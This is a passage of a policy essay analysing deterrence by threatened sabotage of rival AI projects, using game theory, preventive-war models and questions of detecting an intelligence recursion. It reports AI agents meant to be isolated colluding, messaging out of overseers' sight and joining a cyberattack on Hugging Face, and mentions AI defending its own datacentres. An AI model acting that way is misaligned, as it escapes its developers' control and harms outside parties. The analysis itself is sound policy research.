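With these numbers, deterrence works only when the stakes are between 5 and 30. Below 5, sabotage harms the rival more than it helps. Above 30, the leader would rather take a 30% chance of success than settle for permitted development. When the stakes reach 100, the s needed to deter the leader rises to 0.89, from 0.4 in the baseline, while the rival is willing to attack at any s above 0.035. When s is between 0.035 and 0.89, the rival's threat is credible but does not deter the leader.

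More reliable sabotage widens the range of stakes over which deterrence works. The range is 7 to 14 at s = 0.5 and about 4 to 110 at s = 0.9. Raising the leader's payoff from permitted development (r) or its loss from failure (k) also helps. With stakes (G) of 100 and s at 0.7, the leader would refrain if r were 23 or if k were 40. If r and k both grew tenfold along with G, the required s would still be 0.4. High stakes undermine deterrence only when the value of winning grows faster than the value of permitted development or the loss from failure.

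Deterrence depends on where the stakes come from and on the leader's motives. The prospect of dominating others raises both G and D. The danger of losing control of the AI raises D but lowers G, which helps deterrence on both sides. If a leader races mainly because it fears a rival's superintelligence, a rival that verifiably holds back gives it most of what it wants, so r is close to G and even weak sabotage deters. A leader that wants to remake the world order does not get most of what it wants from mutual restraint.

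Hendrycks and Khoja discuss a worst-case objection from researchers at RAND, who argue that a state which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the game, r and k are then both zero and the required s is 1, however small G is, so any chance of success makes racing worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the leader races. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, could push the leader towards safer ones, and protecting its project would take resources away from research. They also doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response. These benefits are plausible, but they are benefits of a slower and more hostile race, which is the game's outcome when the threat is credible and deterrence fails.

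### Why promises may not remove the motive for attack

The leader could try to reduce D by promising not to exploit its advantage. The theory of preventive war explains why a promise may not be enough, even between rational states that understand each other's motives and would both prefer peace.

The standard account comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A rising state and a declining one divide something worth 1 in each period. The rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and a higher probability p₂ in every later one. The winner takes everything from then on. Both states value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by c.

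Because war is costly, there is always some division of future benefits that both states prefer to fighting. But the rising state cannot bind itself to that division. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state would give up to avoid a war. The most it can offer now is everything in the first period. The declining state attacks if even that is not enough, which happens when:

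δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the two states start evenly matched and war reduces the declining state's payoff by 1. Suppose also that δ is 0.9, so all periods together are worth 10. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 50% to 55%, the declining state gets 4 by fighting now and up to 4.15 by keeping the peace. If the chance is about to go to 80%, it gets at most 1.9 from peace, so it attacks.

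A decisive strategic advantage means p₂ is close to 1. The declining state can then expect nothing after the first period, so it will fight whenever the cost of fighting is below 4, or two-fifths of everything in dispute.

Fearon stresses that the declining state in his model attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other side is stronger, not because it expects an invasion later. An American assurance that superintelligence would never be used to attack China would therefore address only part of the problem, since China might still have to give way on everything else.

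Fearon illustrates the motive with Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. He thinks this fear contributed to the First World War by making German leaders more willing to risk war in a crisis that had other causes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

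The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. States often keep treaties because other countries can punish violations, for example by cutting trade and military cooperation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would be beyond such punishment, so other countries could not rely on its earlier promises. The essay considers it more likely than not that a state would gain this advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. It suggests that much better lie detection for national leaders, and AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others, could make promises more believable.

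Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of war. Let V be the value of everything the states could divide, and let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining state could each secure by fighting. Bargaining fails when:

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > V − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side measures how much stronger the rising state is about to become. The right side is the surplus that the states save by not fighting, which is all they can offer the declining state to keep it from fighting. If the shift is slow, the states have time to strike new bargains as it happens, but a fast shift can exceed the surplus in a single step.

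For patient states the condition becomes simpler. If war destroys a fraction x of what is in dispute, and the rising state's chance of victory is about to increase by Δ, the declining state attacks when:

Δ(1 − x) > x

A conflict that destroys 5% of the value at stake is worth starting if it prevents a shift of little more than five percentage points in the chance of winning. If the conflict destroys 30%, the shift must be about 43 points. Between evenly matched states the largest possible shift is 50 points, so a war that would destroy more than a third of the value is not worth starting even to prevent certain defeat later. By this reasoning, fear of a rival's superintelligence could easily justify sabotage that does little damage but would rarely justify a nuclear war.

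Applying the result to sabotage is complicated because war settles the dispute permanently in Powell's model, whereas sabotage may only delay an AI project. The rival would then still face the same shift in power and would have to attack again. Powell also describes a separate cause of war: a state may fight because deterring its opponent year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. MAIM requires constant spying and a permanent readiness to attack, so a rival that found this too expensive might prefer one much larger attack.

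In both of these models, the shift in power happens whether or not anyone wants it. Debs and Monteiro (*Known Unknowns*, 2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts result from military investments that states choose to make. That assumption fits AI better, because the leader can decide not to race. They show that if the other side can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and there is peace. MAIM is meant to produce this outcome, and the corresponding condition in the minimal game is sD ≥ c, provided the leader's condition also holds.

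Hidden investment leads to a different result. The investing state may hope to present its new strength as an accomplished fact, and the other state, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their example. In the minimal game, a rival that cannot see what the leader is doing will attack if it thinks the probability of a race is at least:

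c / (sD)

In the baseline, the rival attacks if it thinks the probability that its suspicion is right is above 0.5. If D rises to 100, this threshold falls to 0.05, so the rival would attack even if it thought its suspicion was almost 95% likely to be wrong.

Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. The minimal game has a similar feature when the rival cannot see whether the leader is racing. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, the leader races with probability c/(sD), which leaves the rival indifferent between attacking and not attacking. When sabotage succeeds 70% of the time, half of all attacks hit a leader that was holding back. When it always succeeds, that share rises to 65% because the leader races less often.

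### A trust dilemma or a rush to be first

People who call for an American race to superintelligence assume that it would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should oppose the race, for three reasons. Nuclear-armed rivals would have a motive to attack the project. An AI powerful enough to defeat every army would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even under control, it would give a handful of people enough power to overturn American democracy.

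They consider three ways a racing state might escape attack. It might keep its project secret, which they think is unlikely at the necessary scale. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. Or its rivals might expect to win, but only in a race so close that neither side would have time for safety. Racing also gains the leader little if rivals can steal its models, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

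Katzke and Futerman represent the choice as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Their payoffs are:

| | The other state refrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| A state that refrains gets | 10 | 0 |
| A state that races gets | 2 | 1 |

The table in Katzke and Futerman's paper describes a trust dilemma only if one reads the column player's number first, as here. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both equilibria. With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, which is why the two think an agreement could survive quite imperfect verification.

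That low threshold depends on mutual restraint being worth ten times as much as a mutual race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need at least even odds that the other would refrain before it did so itself. The game's structure also depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A state that valued sole possession of superintelligence at more than 10 would race whatever the other did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman exclude this by assuming that states care mainly about their own survival. The assumption is reasonable for a country that fears domination, but they quote some advocates of the US racing to superintelligence who want lasting military superiority.

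Sabotage would make racing less attractive in this game. If it were damaging enough to reduce the payoff from a mutual race from 1 to below 0, refraining would be the better choice whatever the other state did. MAIM could then substitute for trust between the states.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, predicts that states will race even though they know the technology is unsafe. It uses Tan's idea of a "suicide region" to argue that each government will treat the shared risk of extinction as fixed and concentrate on avoiding defeat. It concludes that deterrence will not help and that the game itself has to change.

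Katzke and Futerman's example shows how this could happen. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider domination by China as bad as extinction, they will build it. But the 20% depends on what China expects the United States to do. If holding back made China more likely to hold back too, and that lowered the chance of China building it to below 10%, the same leaders would hold back. The Lowy Institute article in effect assumes that the other side will race, and on that assumption Katzke and Futerman's payoffs also favour racing.

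### Whether a lead of months could become decisive

The argument that a lead in AI would be decisive depends heavily on the intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja think could turn a lead of months into dominance. They note that most frontier AI companies are planning for such a recursion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

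Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that being first would be decisive. In early 2025 AI was improving at a manageable pace, and China was only about six months behind the United States. China could probably also steal American models if it tried. Finally, nuclear-armed states could probably protect their arsenals well enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation.

The defender of MAIM who commented beneath their essay answers the first point by arguing that if progress speeds up, a gap of a few months can contain a much larger difference in what each side's AI can do. The commenter also suggests that stealing a model is itself a kind of maiming attack, because it reduces the gap. Fearon's theory supports the idea that reducing the gap could be stabilizing. In his 1995 model, a rising state may even want to give away some sources of its strength to avoid being attacked.

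Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden jump. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither side faces an advance by the other in every field at once. In some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, causes interact in such complex ways that more intelligence brings only limited gains. Even where AI helps a great deal, he expects many discoveries to take years to validate and manufacture.

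Fearon's 2025 chapter makes the fullest case that even superintelligence would not be decisive against a nuclear power. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its opponent's weapons or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would require finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and no one could rehearse the whole operation. The opponent could make it harder by using decoys and keeping its command systems off outside networks.

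A perfect defence would be similarly hard to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that could not get its missiles through might smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences. Fearon accepts that AI able to control people's minds on a large scale would overturn his conclusion, but he considers this unlikely.

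He also compares a conflict between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Nuclear weapons make it more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more. In the terms of his 1995 theory, this keeps a declining state's prospects from collapsing. That theory also implies that a preventive attack would be unnecessary if the declining state could commit itself to resisting later demands, and a secure nuclear arsenal makes such a commitment more believable.

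Fearon is persuasive about invasion, and his argument about untestable operations is hard to answer by supposing a more intelligent AI. But he says he has no considered view on whether AI could become an independent threat to security. Nuclear weapons offer little protection against an uncontrolled American AI, so D could still be large for a rival that fears losing everything to one.

Perception may also keep D high. Kreps and colleagues report that Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, argues that leaders could attack because they feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. This fear would partly help MAIM, because deterrence is easiest when the stakes look higher to the rival than to the leader. If the leader doubted it could ever disarm its rival, G would be smaller, but D would still be large if the rival feared being disarmed.

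### The gap in late 2026 and the pace of research

Estimates of the American lead have changed little since Wildeford and Delaney wrote. Volz and Metz reported in the New York Times in September 2026 (*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*) that Western experts generally put it at around six months. Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published that November, and added that the United States had roughly seven times as much computing capacity.

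It is less clear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that China was closing it. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure may be consistent with the American estimates, since two models can score almost the same on a test even if one reached that score months earlier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expected the gap to grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

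A lead of six to nine months is not decisive by any definition used here. The lead has stayed this small despite a large American advantage in computing, which supports Wildeford and Delaney. But the same lead would matter more if research accelerated. Suppose the leader automates its research six months before its rival does, and progress then runs at ten times the earlier pace. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader will have made as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. At twice the earlier pace, it will have made one year's worth.

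It is uncertain how much AI research will accelerate. In a chapter for the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy work at OpenAI, forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable tasks done on a computer. Much AI research consists of such tasks, so such AI could speed it up considerably.

Automating most tasks would not provide the full autonomy that a recursion requires, and shortages of chips and electricity, or the time experiments take, could limit the speed-up. But if the forecast is roughly right, one country could automate its AI research months before the other, with far more computing power to run the automated researchers. Theft would then close less of the gap, because a rival with a stolen model could run fewer copies of it.

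Automation on that schedule would weaken Mazarr's expectation of a long, gradual transition more than his point about turning discoveries into power. Fearon similarly argues in his chapter that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories and armed forces that have learned to use it. Software is an exception, since a state could use new cyberweapons almost immediately. A recursion might therefore give a state a large lead in AI well before military dominance, and a nuclear-armed rival would still have some time to act.

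### What officials appear to believe

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. Katzke and Futerman observed at the time that the recommendation had not yet had much influence on policy. Most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require racing for superintelligence.

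Mazarr found much the same attitude more than a year later. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. In the reports he had seen, the Chinese experts who expected a gradual competition also thought China could gain lasting influence as other countries adopted its open models.

The reported mood had become more urgent by September 2026, when Chinese leader Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. Many people hoped for an agreement on the pace of AI development, but few expected a serious one. Volz and Metz wrote that China and the United States both saw the race as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage. ABC News reported that both were also expressing concern about the risks.

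None of this shows that either government accepts the premise behind MAIM. A state can badly want the upper hand and still consider losing it bearable, as both countries already do with many military technologies. Public concern about AI risks could also reflect many different fears, including accidents and terrorism.

If the two governments change their beliefs at different times, the order matters. Suppose American leaders decide that a lead would be decisive, so that G is 100, while Chinese leaders still expect a gradual contest and D is only 4. China then has no reason to attack, and the United States races without interference. Mazarr allows that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change minds quickly. If only an American recursion already under way convinced Chinese leaders, D would rise after the United States had committed to the race. A Chinese threat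 would then be too late to deter the race, but China could still attack.

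## Whether dangerous progress can be detected in time

A threat of sabotage can also fail because the rival notices a race too late or sees one where there is none. The minimal game excludes both mistakes, but a real intelligence service would have to decide what counts as racing, find out whether another state is doing it, and leave its government enough time to act.

### What counts as racing

The proposal's main red line is an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from the AI-assisted research that companies were already doing in 2025. A red line on an activity has an advantage over one on a model's capabilities, because a company has to choose to hand its research over to AI, while a capability can emerge unplanned. Abecassis points out that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at, for example, finding flaws in software. They can also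 make a finished model much more capable through further training and better tools. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, adds that standard tests often miss important capabilities, so a test score is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. These problems would affect the example red line in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which is training a model with advanced cyberattack abilities.

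Even a recursion has no obvious starting point, because companies automate their research task by task. Anthropic has published a graph of how much of its research and development is done by AI at various levels of autonomy. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolated the graph's trend to get a date of late 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher". They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The trend towards that point is gradual, which allows the salami slicing that Abecassis describes.

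The baseline payoffs illustrate this tactic. Suppose the leader reaches superintelligence in ten equal steps, and the rival loses 1 at each step, for a total loss of 10. Sabotage at any step brings the rival a loss of 3.5 and prevents 0.7 of the loss from that step, so a rival that judges each step separately never attacks. A rival that looks ahead counts all the remaining losses, which total 10 at the first step. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the rival thinks the leader is at least 50% likely to complete all ten steps. Small steps therefore help the leader mainly by keeping the rival unsure how far the leader will go.

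They also use up the time in which an attack makes sense. After six of the ten steps, the rival has only 4 left to lose. Sabotage would reduce that loss by 2.8 on average but cause the rival a loss of 3.5, so it would no longer attack even if it were certain of the leader's intentions. If most of the harm comes at the end, as it might with a recursion, the rival can wait longer and still have reason to attack.

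AI research in late 2026 is a hard case for the proposal's definition of a recursion. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, studied Anthropic from August to October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. This is not yet a recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because people still do part of the work.

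However, a rival might care more about the speed of AI progress than about autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the danger with a recursion that makes progress ten times as fast. Anthropic's overall progress is about twice as fast, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be making the company's researchers about ten times as productive to achieve this, since progress also depends on computing power. A red line at "ten times faster" could therefore be far away or already crossed, depending on whether the two governments agreed to measure overall progress or researcher productivity.

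Anthropic's safety policy shows that even a precise line can be hard to apply. Its threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. In a stock-market filing that November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it already had.

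Anthropic and METR applied the same written rule and had access to Anthropic's internal data. Under MAIM, a foreign government would have to apply a looser rule with much less information.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent does not need a precise line. They note that laws often use vague terms such as "reasonable", and that tax law, which mostly avoids them, is particularly fragile. States could begin with an approximate line and use regular talks to explain how they would respond to particular developments. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", mean too little to influence anyone. Delaney defends ambiguity with the example of Russian jets and drones. Nobody has specified what one would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were certain that none would be shot down.

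In that example the threshold is vague, but NATO can see each jet on radar, so Russia can learn from each flight what NATO will tolerate. A leader that automates more of its research and meets no response cannot tell whether the rival accepted the change or failed to notice it. A vague threshold may still lead a cautious leader to stay well below it, but it offers little protection against a leader that believes nobody can see what it is doing.

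### What a rival can see

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on AI projects is easy. They write that at most companies, a spy would need only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Jason Ross Arnold, in his AI Frontiers commentary on observability, is much less confident that states could follow each other's progress.

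One of Arnold's concerns is that governments would watch the wrong things. The proposal emphasizes computing power, chips and datacentres, but progress can also come from new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed the model with much less money and infrastructure than American companies needed for their leading models, and partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them, which suggests that American intelligence agencies had given them no clear warning.

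DeepSeek-R1 is good evidence that a government can misjudge how much a rival gets out of its hardware. It is weaker evidence that a government would miss a recursion, because the model brought DeepSeek closer to the leading companies without giving it a dangerous lead. A recursion would also need enormous computing power to run thousands of automated researchers and their experiments, so chips and datacentres remain a reasonable guide to who could attempt one. It is harder to tell from them whether anyone is attempting one, because a datacentre can switch from serving customers to running automated research within a week.

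Arnold also worries about how many places a rival would have to watch. At least a dozen American companies develop frontier models, some at several sites, and other companies do so in allied countries. The number matters less if only the few companies with the most computing power could sustain a recursion, but a rival would still have to judge what each of them was doing.

Arnold thinks Chinese companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because they work closely with a state that faces few limits on surveillance at home. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, but outsiders can learn little from a released model about how a company now does its research. MAIM is supposed to restrain both the United States and China, but China may be much better able to enforce it.

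Spying could itself cause conflict. A spy who can see how close a company is to superintelligence can usually see how it got there, and might copy its methods. A company that finds an intruder in its network cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to check its progress or to steal its methods. Arnold notes that failed spy missions nearly caused dangerous escalation even in the Cold War, when the superpowers tolerated some spying. He also expects states to try to avoid sabotage by spreading false information that understates their progress.

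Cold War arms control offers a partial remedy. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 expressly allowed each side to monitor the other by its own means and prohibited interference with that monitoring. States would have more reason to break a similar promise about AI, because a look inside an AI company may help a rival build a better model, while a satellite photograph of a missile silo does little to help a rival build a missile.

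*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, is more optimistic. It argues that a determined intelligence service would probably notice any large secret project with many researchers and AI chips. It estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. An agency could watch a group of that size for unexplained absences or changes of employer. This is a good argument that a secret project would probably be detected in a country that has banned such research. Under MAIM, however, the most dangerous projects will probably be at well-known companies, and the difficulty is knowing what happens inside them.

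Even people with inside access can find dangerous progress hard to detect. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the test results. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant. A spy who stole it would have more evidence but still couldn't tell clearly how much progress had accelerated.

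A developer can also miss what its own AI is doing. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

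The leader's own government may know even less than its companies. Existing mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or do not specify what to report, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The paper recommends tracking what fraction of research contributions come from AI and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. *The Closing Window* warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

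The rival's threat is aimed at a government, so deterrence depends on that government knowing what its own companies are doing. If officials in Washington do not know that an American company has begun a recursion, fear of Chinese sabotage will not lead them to stop it. They might also assure China in good faith that no recursion was under way. If China found out otherwise, it would have reason to doubt their later assurances.

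### How false alarms change the game

Arnold describes two kinds of error the United States might make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to attack, when China was only building a national cloud-computing service. It might also miss a powerful new model design and fail to act until China had superintelligence.

The minimal game can include both errors. After the leader chooses, the rival may receive an alarm, with probability d if the leader is racing and probability f if it is doing permitted work. Suppose d = 0.8 and f = 0.1. With the baseline payoffs, the rival should attack if it thinks a race is at least 50% likely.

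Suppose also that, before any alarm, the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the leader is racing. Out of 100 such situations, 10 would be races and would raise 8 alarms, while the other 90 would raise 9 false alarms. An alarm is correct 8 times out of 17, or 47% of the time, so the rival should ignore it. If f is 0.05, the other 90 would raise only 4.5 false alarms, so an alarm is correct 64% of the time and the rival should attack.

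The 10% chance of a race is an assumption, though, and the actual chance depends on whether the threat works. If the threat deterred the leader completely, there would be no races and every alarm would be false. The rival would lose 3.5 by responding to an alarm, so it would stop responding, and the leader could then race safely. Complete deterrence is therefore not an equilibrium when alarms can be false, even if the rival would attack a race it could see clearly.

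There is an equilibrium in which both sides sometimes take risks. The leader races with probability p, and the rival attacks after an alarm with probability q. The rival is willing to vary its response only if an alarm is exactly 50% likely to be correct, which requires as many correct alarms as false ones:

pd = (1 − p)f

With d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, p is 0.11.

The leader must also be indifferent between its two choices. An attack lowers its average payoff from racing from 10 to −4. Suppose that successful sabotage of permitted work costs the leader as much as successful sabotage of a race. An attack then lowers its average payoff from refraining from 2 to −6.4. Racing and refraining are equally good when:

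10 − 14dq = 2 − 8.4fq

This gives q = 0.77, meaning the rival attacks after 77% of alarms. The leader races 11% of the time, and half of all alarms are false.

The probabilities can represent each side's uncertainty about the other, since governments do not choose at random. China may not know, for instance, whether a cautious or a reckless faction controls American policy. In this equilibrium the rival attacks about 14% of the time, and half of these attacks hit a leader that was holding back. The leader completes a race about 6% of the time. The threat of attack still helps, because without it the leader would always race.

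Better intelligence helps, but in a limited way.

| Chance that a race raises an alarm (d) | Chance that permitted work raises one (f) | How often the leader races | How often the rival attacks after an alarm | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 27% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 11% | 77% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 6% | 74% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 1% | 61% | 50% |

More accurate alarms make races and false alarms rarer in the same proportion. Half of all alarms are still false, because that share depends on the rival's stakes and not on the accuracy of its detection. If those stakes are higher, with D at 100, a 5% suspicion is enough for the rival to attack, and 95% of alarms would be false in equilibrium. A rival that believes its survival is at risk would therefore mostly attack states that were not racing.

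If the rival misses too many races, it cannot deter them even by attacking after every alarm. When f is 0.1, deterrence requires d to be at least 0.63. If d is lower, the leader races, and a rival that understands this has reason to attack without waiting for an alarm. MAIM could therefore be lopsided. If China could detect 80% of American races and the United States only 50% of Chinese ones, fear of sabotage might restrain the United States but not China.

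Even accurate alarms do not guarantee the better outcome, because the hostile equilibrium in which the leader always races and the rival always attacks remains possible. The leader must also believe that the rival will attack if there is an alarm and will not attack otherwise.

The rival might want to commit in advance to attacking after every alarm. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, this would deter the leader completely, and the rival would lose only 0.35 on average from needless attacks, compared with 1.1 in the mixed equilibrium. Arnold mentions that states could activate sabotage plans automatically. But because the leader would be deterred, every attack under such a policy would hit a state that was obeying the rules, and that state would find this hard to accept.

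Inspections seem to be a better way to detect dangerous progress, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this argument circular because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would need a working threat to obtain inspections. He argues that a state could avoid this problem only by threatening something not clearly connected with dangerous AI, such as ordinary datacentres or assets outside AI. He finds no precedent for such threats and expects states to resist them as blackmail.

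The circle is easier to break if the rival responds to an uncertain alarm by demanding an inspection instead of attacking. In the earlier example, 8 of the 17 alarms are correct. If a racing leader refuses inspection 90% of the time and an innocent one refuses 30% of the time, 73% of the leaders that refuse are racing, which is enough evidence for the rival to attack. The rival can threaten to attack a leader that refuses without already having inspections in place, and an innocent leader can avoid the attack by letting the inspectors in.

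This works only if innocent leaders usually accept. In the example, a refusal justifies an attack only if innocent leaders refuse less than 80% of the time. Companies have honest reasons to refuse, since inspectors might learn secrets that would help a competitor. Anthropic gave this reason for removing material from METR's assessment, even though METR was not working for a rival state. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a facility and report only whether it complied with the rules. They call this idea speculative, and Arnold objects that the necessary tools do not yet exist and might arrive too late.

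### Whether the warning comes early enough

A correct alarm is useful only if the rival still has time to respond. MAIM therefore needs a timing condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until a recursion becomes decisive

A recursion is decisive here once sabotage can no longer stop the leader from gaining its advantage. This could happen well before the leader has new weapons, because a sufficiently advanced AI might defend its own datacentres or help its developers move the work elsewhere.

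METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of how long detection can take. It lasted 11 weeks, although the company cooperated and let the team interview about 15 employees. Almost four months passed between the date of the July models and METR's public judgment that they might have crossed Anthropic's threshold. An intelligence agency would have more staff and could watch continuously, but it would have to work without permission.

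A warning also has to convince the people who make decisions. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters in the days and weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but some senior American officials refused to believe that the American monopoly was over until they saw further evidence. Superintelligence would probably leave no equally clear trace, and experts might disagree for some time about whether it had arrived. Even a clear alarm may not prompt action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to its agents' suspicious communication, but staff decided that the evaluation did not have to stop.

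Chinese leaders might make a different mistake and dismiss their spies' accurate reports of an American recursion as unimportant. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, will lead to superintelligence.

The rival may need only days to act if it has already gained access to the leader's computer systems and decided which findings would justify an attack. But if detection takes three months and decision and action take one month each, the rival needs five months in total. It would have seven months to spare if the recursion takes a year to become decisive, but would be two months too late if the recursion takes three months. If AI progress runs at ten times its earlier pace, the leader will gain more than four years' worth of progress during those five months, and even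 a successful attack may not take it away.

One of the main disagreements about MAIM is therefore how long a recursion would take. Arnold thinks a recursion might follow the "fast takeoff" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which would last minutes, hours or days, too short for any government to respond reliably. Abecassis says only that some people find it plausible that a recursion would be too fast to identify and answer. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to him a timescale of days to weeks, which does not appear in his essay. They reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to respond.

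Forecasts from late 2026 suggest that dangerous progress would take months rather than days. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen, they will be less than a year apart. One of the simple models they consult predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. Cotra reaches a similar figure by assuming that the current acceleration continues to compound. A well-prepared rival could respond within that time, but one that needed several months to decide would have little time left to act.

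The year in these forecasts starts from AI research as it was in November 2026, not from the day a company hands all its research to AI. If a rival waits for full autonomy, much of the available time may already have passed. Abecassis makes a related objection to the proposal's red line, arguing that by the time a company deploys AI that can carry out a recursion, very little separates acceptable work from a decisive advantage.

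Takeoff can also be too slow for MAIM to matter. Delaney observes that a very fast takeoff would catch China unprepared, but China could keep up with a very slow one, so the United States might never gain a decisive lead. He thinks takeoff will likely last months to years, which would probably give China time to notice and respond.

The rival could give itself more time by drawing its line earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. But without inspections, an early line produces more false alarms, because the first stages of a race look like ordinary research. If moving the line raised f from 0.1 to 0.3, the leader would race 27% of the time instead of 11%.

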